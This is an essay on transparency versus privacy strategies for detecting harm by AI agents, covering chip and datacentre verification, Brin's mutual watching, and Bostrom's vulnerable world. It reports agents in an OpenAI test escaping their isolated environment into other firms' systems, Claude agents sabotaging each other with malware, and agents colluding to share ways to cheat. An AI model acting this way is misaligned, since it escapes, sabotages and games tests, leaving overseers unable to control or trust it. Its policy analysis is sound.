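# Radical Transparency or Privacy: Two Security Strategies for a World of Many AI Agents

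## What must be detected and what can be watched

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. For example, an agent with a browser and a credit card can book a flight that a chatbot could only recommend. Most of the work people give agents is harmless. But a few agents, or a few of the people behind them, may do serious harm, and someone has to detect it in time to stop it.

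People who have thought about this problem tend to favor one of two strategies. Some would make AI work public, and a few would make the rest of life public too. Others would keep data private and build tools that verify only the facts that safety depends on. To choose between these strategies, we first need to know something about what a harmful act looks like from outside and who can see it.

### One dominant system or many agents

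Definitions of an agent vary between fields, so *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses four conditions rather than a single definition. A product had to do most of a task without constant input from its user. It had to break a broad goal into steps, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own. It had to change things in its surroundings, for instance by writing to a computer, rather than only talk as a chatbot does. It also had to handle vague instructions and new tasks. The index lists thirty widely used products.

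An agent's power to change things is what matters for security. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats this power as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that when a system acts by itself, people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

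The problem of detection depends heavily on how many such systems there are and who runs them. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a range from a "unipolar" world, where one global authority controls a single superintelligent system and keeps order through strict surveillance, to a "multipolar" world, where many AI agents, people and mixed groups cooperate under shared protocols, institutions and norms. A single authority could permanently impose its values on everyone, become corrupt, or fail all at once. In a multipolar world, many actors could gain the means to carry out devastating attacks, and they could get stuck in races that nobody wants.

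With one dominant system, everyone knows what to inspect, and the hard question is whether any outsider has the authority to inspect it. With many agents under different owners, each owner sees only part of the activity and has reasons to keep that part from rivals. Inspecting the agents one at a time may also miss what they can do together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that can produce a financial report none of them could produce alone. One agent assigns the work, another searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and another runs the calculations. A group could carry out a harmful project in the same way, and testing any single agent would not reveal that ability. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think responsibility becomes so hard to trace in large groups of agents that centralised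 oversight may be impossible.

Groups of agents can also go wrong in ways that no member does alone. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI compares this to an ant colony, which behaves differently in kind from a single ant, and warns that attacking and defending cyber agents could keep escalating against each other. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) lists secret collusion among the threats, along with privacy breaches that spread quickly from agent to agent. These are mostly warnings about what could happen at scale, based more on argument than on observed cases.

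However, many agents run on the same few models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the thirty products they studied ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Three companies are therefore in a position to watch a large part of the agent world, however many owners the agents have. Open weights limit what these companies can see. These are the published numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can download and run where no company is watching. Nobody can recall them after release. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months.

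### Some terms

A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers until the network performs well. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. Inference means running a finished model, whether to answer a question or to drive an agent. Training and inference both use compute, which is computing power measured in chips or arithmetic operations.

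Four other words get mixed up more often.

- Secrecy means hiding a fact from outsiders. A company that trains a model in an unmarked building and tells nobody is keeping a secret.
- Privacy means control over who learns what. A tenant shows payslips to a landlord on the understanding that the landlord will not show them to the neighbours.
- Surveillance means watching people or activities systematically, usually in case something turns up. A street camera films everyone who walks past it.
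- Verification means checking whether someone keeps to an agreed rule. A weighbridge tells an inspector whether a lorry is over the limit, and tells the inspector nothing about the cargo.

Verification can turn into surveillance, as when an inspector starts opening the lorries, perhaps without any change in authority or funding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) favours verification but warns that, without restraint, it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. A developer with something to hide can also present ordinary secrecy as concern for its users' privacy.

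### Three test cases

We will test both strategies on three cases that leave very different traces: an undeclared training run, a person using a model to prepare an attack, and an agent exceeding its instructions.

If a company or government trains a powerful model without making the disclosures a law or treaty requires, it still leaves physical traces, because the many chips involved use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draw about 130 megawatts. Sites with several times as many chips use as much power as a small city, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and satellites can detect the buildings, the heat and the transmission lines. Buying the chips also leaves records.

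Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge satellite detection reliable above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and doubtful below that. They also cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the world holds 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but the facilities it had identified housed only 15% of the total. A determined search could find more, since Epoch used public sources and looked only for large, visible sites. Still, knowing who bought a chip does not establish where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

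Once a datacentre has been found, its power draw can help show whether it is training AI, because training leaves a pattern in it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Detecting training with a meter for the whole facility is harder, because the meter picks up a regular rhythm, and other kinds of work with a similar rhythm will also trigger a detection.

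A person who uses a model to prepare an attack leaves almost none of this, because the work takes very little computing. The main traces are the conversation, which normally sits on the servers of the company that runs the model, and whatever the person buys, builds or does in the physical world.

A shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026 comes close to this case. Police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company's software had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning, so the company banned the account but did not go to the police. It discovered a second account only after the suspect's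 name became public. O'Leary does not say how far the model figured in any preparation, so the fit with the test case is loose. But the letter shows where such a system can fail. The software flagged the account eight months ahead, but the company had trouble judging what the flag meant and recognising the same person under another account. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that it would now refer the first account to the police. He does not address how many harmless users the looser criteria will also catch.

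When an agent exceeds its instructions, there may be no guilty person to find. Someone gives it a legitimate task, and it reaches the goal by a route that nobody authorised. Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* (2026) discusses the best-known instance, from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and into other companies' systems. Such an act leaves log entries with the agent's operator and with the owners of the systems it touched. A power meter would show nothing odd, because the agent runs on declared chips in a declared building. The outsider whose system the agent enters may not know that it is dealing with an AI, because most of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined do not, by default, disclose this to third parties.

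### Where one can look

The traces lie in six places, and a different party controls access to each.

- Chips. Security features inside a chip could record what it has run, and devices outside it could intercept the data passing between chips or measure their power. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around most of these methods until research on them advances considerably.
- Data centres. Satellites, electricity meters and visiting inspectors all work at this level. One estimate from 2023, by Pilz and Heim, put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at about 500 worldwide. Builders have added many since, but a list of that order is one that inspectors could work through.
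- Research inside AI companies. Code, experiments and plans are visible mainly to staff, so outsiders depend on audits, interviews and whistleblowers. Even insiders may see less than they did, because developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and the Singapore Consensus warns that people may struggle to understand the resulting system of oversight.
- Conversations with models. The company that runs the model can read these unless it has arranged not to keep them. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, there is no such company.
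- Agents' actions on other systems. Websites, banks and cloud providers each hold a fragment. Joining the fragments requires some way of telling which agent did what and for whom, and this is why the Singapore Consensus includes traceable identity and auditability among its ten principles for managing agents.
- People's physical lives. Phones, street cameras and purchase records already cover much of this ground. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, point out that a biological attack, unlike a cyberattack, at least involves something physical to observe. But the something may be a small laboratory with a handful of people in it, and they think that preventing such attacks by monitoring would take a level of observation comparable to a pervasive surveillance state.

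An undeclared training run shows up mostly in the first two places. An attacker's preparations show up mostly in conversations and physical life, and a straying agent mostly in logs that several firms hold. So a strategy can work very well on one test case and be nearly useless on another, as closer monitoring of chips would have been in Tumbler Ridge.

### The two strategies and how to judge them

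The case for openness rests on distrust of small groups with exclusive information. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* argues that a government that wants to regulate an AI company must now rely on that company's own employees for up-to-date technical advice, and they have an obvious conflict of interest. The plan proposes total research transparency, in which rival AI projects would let one another and the public see nearly all their AI research. Outsiders could then catch mistakes in a safety argument, and both companies and governments would find it harder to abuse their power. The plan would still protect model weights and leave ordinary low-risk use unrecorded. More radical versions extend openness to daily life, provided that those who watch can also be watched. Peterson and colleagues accept that mutual surveillance would destroy privacy, but think it could limit abuses, whereas one-way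 surveillance tends to produce them.

The case for privacy starts from two ways in which surveillance can fail. Governments could know everything about everyone and use it for control, or they could know too little to stop a small group with a cheap and terrible weapon (Garfinkel 2018). Reducing one risk usually increases the other. Garfinkel hopes to soften that trade-off and gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer who opens a bag learns everything in it, while an officer with a perfectly accurate dog learns only whether it holds a bomb. Information technology might do the same for data, an idea that later writers developed under the name of structured transparency. The strongest motive is political as much as moral, because people and states may agree to a narrow check when they would refuse a full search, and a check can't protect anyone if everyone refuses it. The approach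 depends on accuracy, since each false alarm leads to a search of an innocent person's bag.

Two standards for judging between the strategies are deterrence and resistance to abuse. Deterrence is the degree to which the prospect of discovery changes what people do beforehand. It applies readily to a government planning a secret training run, but less surely to someone who expects to die in the attack. It applies to a straying agent mainly through its owner, who can take more care. Resistance to abuse is how well a strategy holds up if the watchers are corrupt, careless or replaced by worse ones. This matters because a monitoring system will probably outlast the officials who built it.

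A method is feasible worldwide if it still works when some countries decline to take part and when dangerous work needs less equipment than it used to. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about supervising known facilities and tracking new chips, even as the compute needed for a violation falls. They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first, as sites shrink and more buildings could hold one. They considered only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or national sovereignty.

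## Brin's transparent society, in which everyone can watch everyone

The idea that everyone should be able to watch everyone comes mainly from *The Transparent Society* (1998), by the physicist and science fiction writer David Brin. Brin was writing about street cameras and databases, and has since applied the same reasoning to AI, most fully in *AIlien Minds* (2026).

### The two cities

The first chapter of Brin's 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, "The Challenge of an Open Society", describes two cities of the near future. Both have cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one city the pictures go only to the police, who scan them for offences and perhaps for unwelcome opinions. In the other, anyone can use a wristwatch to see the pictures from any camera. A woman walking home late checks that nobody is lurking round the corner. A police officer takes great care when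 arresting a teenage shoplifter because she knows that strangers are watching. Citizens can also look into police headquarters, including the room from which officers control the cameras.

The first city has one-way surveillance, while the second has reciprocal transparency, where the people being watched can also watch the watchers. Brin admits that he would find either city hard to get used to and that the story may oversimplify. The second city also keeps some privacy, since it bans cameras from some indoor places and treats homes as off limits. But Brin thinks the cameras are coming whatever anyone does, so the only real choice is who gets to see the pictures.

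### The argument and its premises

Brin's argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can stop the spread of surveillance.
2. Privacy rules bind ordinary people more than they bind the powerful.
3. When everyone can see what everyone else does, people can hold the powerful to account.

So people who want to stay free should demand to see, and give up trying to hide.

Brin's claim that surveillance will spread has held up well for cameras. In 1998 he counted more than 300,000 of them in Britain, and he expected them to shrink until no law could keep them out. The novelist Cory Doctorow called this view a counsel of defeat, in a passage that the Libertarian Futurist Society (2010) reprinted. That is a little unfair, because Brin thinks cameras are inevitable but doesn't think openness is.

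The claim is weaker for encrypted data. Brin, in *Encryption is not the answer* (2017), holds that each decade's codes are easily broken in the next. He had earlier pointed to the FBI's dispute with Apple over a dead gunman's iPhone, which ended when the FBI got into the phone without Apple's help. But breaking into one phone is much easier than reading everyone's, and encryption that fails against a determined agency can still make mass surveillance too expensive. AI work is also hard to watch, because a camera in a data centre can show racks of chips but not what they are computing. Finding that out requires the owner's records, which cheaper cameras won't provide.

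The claim that privacy rules bind the weak more than the strong has better support. Brin says he knows of no society whose ordinary people kept elites from watching them for long. He describes a "ratchet effect", in which limits on surveillance hold until a disaster frightens the public into dropping them. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann, in the Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, give an example from the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency. William Binney, then a senior official there, developed a prototype called ThinThread that kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually used a system without those protections.

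However, if we can't trust a government to obey privacy laws, it is unclear why we should trust it to open all its files, as Brin's remedy requires. Brin answers that people can watch what an official does, even though nobody can verify what the official knows. I think this is right about visible acts, such as an arrest, but less convincing about secret ones, since nobody can verify that an agency has opened every file either. Brin's second city also depends on a privacy rule, which keeps cameras out of homes. He would presumably reply that people who can watch others are better able to catch anyone who breaks that rule.

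Brin argues by analogy that visibility leads to accountability. Diners in a crowded restaurant mostly don't stare at one another, partly because other people would catch them staring. If paper screens separated the tables, a snoop could poke a hole and watch without risk of being caught. Being seen restrains diners because they are roughly equal and a disapproving look is punishment enough, but a citizen is much weaker than a secret police force and can't punish it with a look.

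Brin reports that crime in and near the areas under camera in the English town of King's Lynn fell to one seventieth of its former level. But the footage went to the police, as in Brin's first city. Even if the cameras caused the drop, it doesn't show what public access would add.

Publicity can also fail because nobody acts on it. McCluskey, in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, gives the example of politicians who receive campaign contributions in return for limits on sugar imports. Such deals survive exposure because each voter loses too little to vote differently. In other cases, people act on what they see and do harm. A town that despises gay people or atheists would find them more easily if it could see everything. According to a summary of his talk *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, Brin also worries about a 51% majority that openly votes to suppress the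 other 49%, and he hopes for a culture in which nosiness is the least popular vice. Such a culture may be worth hoping for, but a security plan can't assume it will exist.

Some institutions need secrecy to work. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain Ethereum who came to defend privacy, gives the example of voting. If people can prove how they voted, others can pay or punish them for their votes.

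### Schneier's objection and Brin's reply

The book's best-known critic, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008), argues in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* that when two parties with unequal power disclose the same information, the more powerful one gains more. Suppose a police officer stops you and asks for identification. The officer can use your name to search databases, open a file on you or put you on a watch list. If you ask to see the officer's identification in return, you can do nothing comparable with it.

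Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much they benefit from new information. He gives no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate the idea. If a citizen with power 1 and an agency with power 3 each have 2 units of information, the citizen gets 2¹ = 2 units of benefit and the agency gets 2³ = 8. If full transparency then doubles each side's information to 4 units, the citizen gets 4¹ = 4 and the agency gets 4³ = 64, so the gap between them grows from 6 to 60. The formula is a metaphor, and nobody has measured power this way.

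Schneier therefore wants openness mainly from government. He thinks forcing government to be open narrows the gap in power between it and the public and is generally good, while forcing ordinary people to be open widens that gap. He would point cameras at the police and at offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists. Watching the powerful from below is usually called sousveillance, a term from the engineer Steve Mann that replaces the French "sur" ("over") in "surveillance" with "sous" ("under").

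Schneier's own example is Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom the New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. A detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. Prosecutors then offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges.

Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, replies that if power multiplies the value of information, it also multiplies the value of information that only the powerful have, so a world full of secrets would suit them even better. Citizens can also increase their own power by pooling their efforts. Democracies have long set elites against one another, as when regulators take on tycoons, and campaigning organisations let thousands of people act together against a company or a ministry. Brin also objects to one-way openness, in which only the powerful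 are watched, because somebody has to decide who counts as powerful enough, and the powerful will probably control that decision.

I find the reply about secrets persuasive but limited. It shows that secrecy can be worse than openness, but Schneier can accept this, since he wants to end government secrecy while protecting citizens' privacy. The reply about pooling works better for scandals than for everyday encounters, because a campaigning organisation can take up one case like Crespo's but can't attend every traffic stop. One of Schneier's readers made a better suggestion on Brin's behalf, to log every search an officer makes and let the public inspect the log. This would make abuse easier to find, but the officer would still hold the power of arrest.

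A transparent society would also be hard to reach, because surveillance arrives one system at a time and each new system shifts power towards whoever controls it. A LessWrong essay that shares its title with Brin's book, *The Transparent Society: A radical transformation that we should probably undergo*, drew the objection that the change would stop halfway, with ordinary lives made visible while the people at the top found some reason, such as national security, to keep theirs private. The essay's author replied that a half-finished change should then be undone completely. But the people with the power to undo it would be the ones gaining from it.

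### Rival AIs that expose one another

Brin applies almost the same reasoning to AI. In his Wired essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), he proposed that powerful AIs watch each other's schemes and "tattle" when they find something bad. An AI that helped stop a harmful act would earn more memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Brin doubts that any government agency could keep up with AIs as they get smarter, but thinks rival AIs might.

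In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) sets out what it would take for AIs to watch one another. The most powerful AIs must be separate individuals, because systems controlled by one company or government can't be true rivals. They need rewards for exposing each other's faults. Those that grow while behaving well should reproduce by splitting into smaller entities, so that none becomes too big for fair competition. In an interview for Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin also called for every agent to have a unique digital licence. Without some such identifier, an AI could report misconduct, but nobody would know which agent to hold responsible.

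In August 2026 Brin, in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, called competition under well-defined incentives "the only conceivable route to anything like a soft landing". He was responding to an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Researchers gave three Claude agents incompatible instructions for the same software project and didn't tell them about each other. The agents came to treat one another as saboteurs and attacked each other's work with malicious software. Brin sees this as an example of competition without rules. That is a fair reading, but the experiment didn't test his remedy, since it offered no rewards for reporting misconduct.

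A second case from 2026 fits Brin's argument less well. *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* (Policy Tensor, 2026) describes how agents in an OpenAI test found a way to communicate. According to the evaluation group METR, most of their messages came to be about sharing ideas, mainly ways to cheat. These agents had similar tasks and nothing to gain from exposing each other. Brin would say this is why rewards for exposing others matter, and he may be right. But with most agents running on the same three families of models, many supposed rivals would be similar models that miss the same problems.

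Rewarding an AI with computing power for each successful accusation also gives it a reason to make false accusations. Someone has to judge the accusations, hand out the rewards and stop the winners from growing too strong. One of Brin's readers told him that competitive games need rules and referees, and Brin agreed "at all levels". But the referee would then hold a great deal of power, so the scheme also needs a way to watch the referee. Brin concedes that some AI will try to cheat in ways he can't foresee, and says that at some point "you must trust your children", even though his theory is based on accountability.

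### Multipolar active shields

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann take up Brin's idea of mutual watching but reject his openness. They worry that technology may let a few people kill almost everyone, and that a world government strong enough to prevent this might itself destroy or enslave civilisation. In their Foresight Institute chapter, they propose a "multipolar active shield", a network of sensors and machines that detects attacks and responds to them. The shield is multipolar because many parties run separate parts of it. The designers assume that any part could become corrupt, so each part monitors the others, and the rest can together overpower any part that goes rogue.

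The shield would work roughly as follows.

- Sensors watch for dangerous uses of technology and keep what they record encrypted.
- Software checks the encrypted data against criteria that the parties have agreed on in advance, and reveals information to people only when something meets them.
- If the software detects an attack, machines stop it. Their designs and rules are open to inspection, and any that can kill carry a recorder whose footage becomes public after a delay.

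The monitoring resembles Garfinkel's bomb-sniffing dog, except that many owners keep dogs and the dogs also check each other. Miller and colleagues prefer it to Brin's second city for two reasons. First, people whose secrets are public can be extorted. Second, even if everyone can see the same information, analysing it is much harder for some people than for others, which could give the better-equipped side a lasting advantage. This second reason resembles Schneier's objection, except that the advantage comes from the ability to process data rather than from police powers.

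Miller and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. The parts of the shield can see when one of them attacks someone, but they may miss one that quietly leaks private data, because a system that hides information from people also hides misuse of that information. Sensors might feed the system false reports. A country that expects its rival to deploy a shield first has a reason to strike before that happens, and they say they have no simple answer to this. They also fear that a shield could become a permanent military takeover. Any state able to build one with safeguards could build one without them, as the NSA did after ThinThread. The shield is therefore better thought of as a list of requirements than as a design, and nobody yet knows how to meet them all at once.

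### Reciprocal transparency on the three test cases

Brin's openness would help expose an undeclared training run, at least inside a country that adopted it. Staff, neighbours, rivals and journalists could all look into a data centre, so the company would struggle to hide a hall of 100,000 chips. In an excerpt from his 2026 book, published in Metro Silicon Valley as *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, Brin argues that a moratorium on AI would drive talent to secret labs in the Himalayas, Siberia or the Gobi. Openness would be no better than a moratorium at reaching such labs in countries that stayed closed.

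The LessWrong essay compares an open country facing a closed one to a chess player whose opponent can see more of the board. Its author hopes that trust and trade would make the open country rich enough to win, and suggests testing this with war games. An open country could at least prove that it was not planning an attack.

Whether mutual watching would stop a person preparing an attack depends on how much privacy remains. The LessWrong essay imagines biotechnology workers who notice that a moody colleague has gone to the lab at three in the morning. It suggests that this kind of watching could protect us from the cheap and terrible weapons that lead the philosopher Nick Bostrom to consider worldwide surveillance. But Brin keeps cameras out of homes, and Miller and colleagues warn that a small building may one day be enough to make a substantial arsenal. An attacker could therefore work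 unseen at home, and preventing this by extending the watching indoors would mean giving up the privacy that Brin said he would never trade away.

If the Tumbler Ridge suspect's conversations with a model had been public, somebody might have judged the danger better than OpenAI's reviewers did. But making everyone's conversations public would also expose those of millions of harmless people, and it would let attackers read any dangerous advice a model had given to earlier ones.

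Brin's approach is best suited to cases where an agent exceeds its instructions. Shared logs would let people combine evidence that several firms now hold separately. If each agent carried a licence, the owner of a damaged system could find out whose agent had damaged it. Little of this requires watching anyone's home, but it does expose the agents' users, since an agent's log of booking flights or reading email also records part of the user's life. Public logs would also help stop an agent only if someone read them in time.

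### Who could understand what millions of agents do

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, expects millions of agents, and Paolo Ardoino, who runs the cryptocurrency company Tether, predicted in 2025 that there might be a trillion within a decade. Suppose a million agents each take a thousand logged actions a day, and a person needs ten seconds to check one action. A reviewer could check 2,880 actions in an eight-hour day, so checking everything would take about 350,000 reviewers. Checking Ardoino's trillion agents at the same rate would take about forty times the world's population.

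Even then, the reviewers might miss the harm, because each action can look innocent alone. One agent's log might not show what the whole group was making, as with Tomašev and colleagues' financial report. For a similar reason, Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that building well-behaved models one at a time won't be enough, and that safety will depend on the world the agents share.

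Brin would have AIs do the watching. In the Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, he says that the most reassuring sight for ordinary humans would be a great variety of "mega minds" holding each other to account. This could help people oversee AIs, because checking an accusation is often easier than finding the misconduct. An AI might search a billion log entries and point to three for a person to read. But if the harm shows only in a pattern across thousands of agents, people would have to trust an AI's account of it or ask a second AI to check that account.

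The people with the most computing power would also learn the most from the same public logs. Schneier's exponent is more than a metaphor here, because chips can be counted. If the public relied on the leading models to interpret the logs, it would be using three companies' products to monitor agents that mostly run on those same products. Open-weight models would let outsiders analyze the logs independently, though these models lag behind the best closed ones.

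## Bostrom's case for worldwide surveillance

Brin would keep cameras out of homes, but somebody might one day build a cheap and terrible weapon in one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that civilisation might survive some inventions only if governments could watch everyone all the time, even at home. He thinks this possibility counts in favour of surveillance and that debates about surveillance have mostly ignored it, but he doesn't conclude that governments should start watching everyone.

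### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back once drawn.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and if he had said nothing, someone else would have made the same discovery. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but the ban would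 have made every physicist guess at the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but scraps would have remained everywhere. Sooner or later people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would happen.

In the public conversation *How civilization could destroy itself*, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, and Bostrom discuss whether such a world is possible. Anderson suggests that life could hardly have evolved on a planet where nuclear explosions came easily. Bostrom answers that some things, such as stacking ten blocks, are easy to do on purpose but never happen by chance.

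The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three parts:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
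- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests pull the other way.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many want money, power or convenience, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (more than a billion people) or a drop of more than 50% in world GDP lasting over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

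Civilisation could be vulnerable in four ways, and surveillance matters much more for some than for others.

- In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups, as with easy nukes.
- In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause destruction. In the Cold War, each superpower could have hit back after a nuclear attack. If a first strike could have disarmed the other side completely, fear alone might have started a war.
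- In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each do a little damage for ordinary reasons. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that our emissions would warm it by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three.
- In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk and nobody means any harm. Before an American bomb test in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons. They had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the yield was 15.

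### From easy weapons to watching everyone

The argument for surveillance mostly concerns Type 1. It runs like this:

1. If invention continues, it may put mass destruction within reach of a great many people.
2. In any large population, a few people would use that power.
3. Punishment won't deter all of them, and no other measure offers general protection.
4. States would therefore have to stop each attack while somebody was still preparing it, which means watching everybody.
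5. One state that refused to watch its people would leave all the others exposed, so something would have to make every state take part.
6. The warning might come only days or hours ahead, and the system would take years to build, so it would have to exist before anyone knew of the weapon.

Bostrom spends most of his argument on the claim that other measures fall short. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Censoring a dangerous discovery doesn't prevent others from making it again. Controls on materials work when a weapon requires something hard to get, such as plutonium, but not when it can be made from something as common as glass.

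The global authority could be a world government, a dominant power or a very robust system of cooperation between states. Bostrom and van der Merwe's *How vulnerable is the world?* uses the word "singleton" for any world order with one decision-making entity. Bostrom compares a country that refused to monitor its people, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. He also accepts that a superpower imposing the system by force would satisfy the hypothesis.

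All this gives a pro tanto reason for worldwide surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Bostrom says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says very little about the drawbacks of surveillance because, he says, readers already know them, and he warns readers not to conclude from this that the drawbacks are small. In the TED conversation he insists on mentioning "massive risks". He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people own the machines.

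### The freedom tag and its price

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what intensive surveillance could look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The Orwellian name is deliberate. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, which classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the computers pass the feed to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, request a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings.

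The system would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until an investigation needed them. Software and human supervisors would watch the officers, but the public would not, so the surveillance would be one-way, with internal controls. In a variant, the computers would send an anonymous clip to 100 random citizens, and the authorities would see it only if at least ten of them thought it worth investigating.

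Bostrom writes that if the price of monitoring one person for a year fell to around $140, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. At that price, monitoring the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion would have cost about $1.08 trillion a year. That was 1.2% of world GDP at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), slightly more than he says. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries raises world GDP to about $135 trillion and lowers the share to 0.8%, so he may have used an adjusted figure. He gives $140 as a price at which the scheme would become affordable and doesn't itemise it. He expects savings on police, courts and prisons to more than cover the cost.

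The money would have to pay for officers as well as tags, so the system is cheap only if the software seldom raises a false alarm. If it flagged each person once a year and an officer spent five minutes on each clip, the world would need about 320,000 officers working 2,000 hours a year. If it flagged each person once a day, the world would need 117 million, and spending the entire $1.08 trillion on their pay would give each officer about $9,200.

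The surveillance system would also have to miss almost nothing. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 7,700 people worldwide. If each of them made one attempt and the police stopped 999 of every 1,000, about eight would succeed. If each success destroyed a city, the result would be horrifying but would probably fall short of devastation as Bostrom defines it. If a single success could start a pandemic that killed billions, the system would almost certainly fail. Bostrom and van der Merwe accept that if a weapon were destructive and easy enough, even one person evading the network would be unacceptable. An imperfect system would therefore give the least protection against such weapons, which are the strongest reason to build it.

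### Whether the weapon will come, and who would use it

Nobody has shown that the urn contains a black ball, and the surest way to show it would be to invent such a technology. Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it.

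Nielsen himself has come to doubt it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and someone who understood the chemistry could start a fire that might spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If it is correct, a civilisation could face such a danger without suspecting it, though the example is not evidence that ours does.

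In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor. Engineers develop technologies step by step from neighbouring ones, so researchers might be able to map the possibilities in advance and avoid the dangerous ones. He compares this to a good car mechanic, who doesn't know every part of a car but knows which groups of parts do what and which are likely to fail. Bostrom partly agrees. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and would discourage research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium. But he warns that studying risks can spread dangerous knowledge, and a map of black balls would help anyone looking for one.

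Another objection is that hardly anybody wants to destroy civilisation. Terrorists usually want something else, and a government can sometimes bargain with them. The few who want destruction for its own sake may not be very competent. Bostrom answers that competence would matter less if weapons were easy to make. He also notes that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. Even halving the apocalyptic residual, he adds, might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%.

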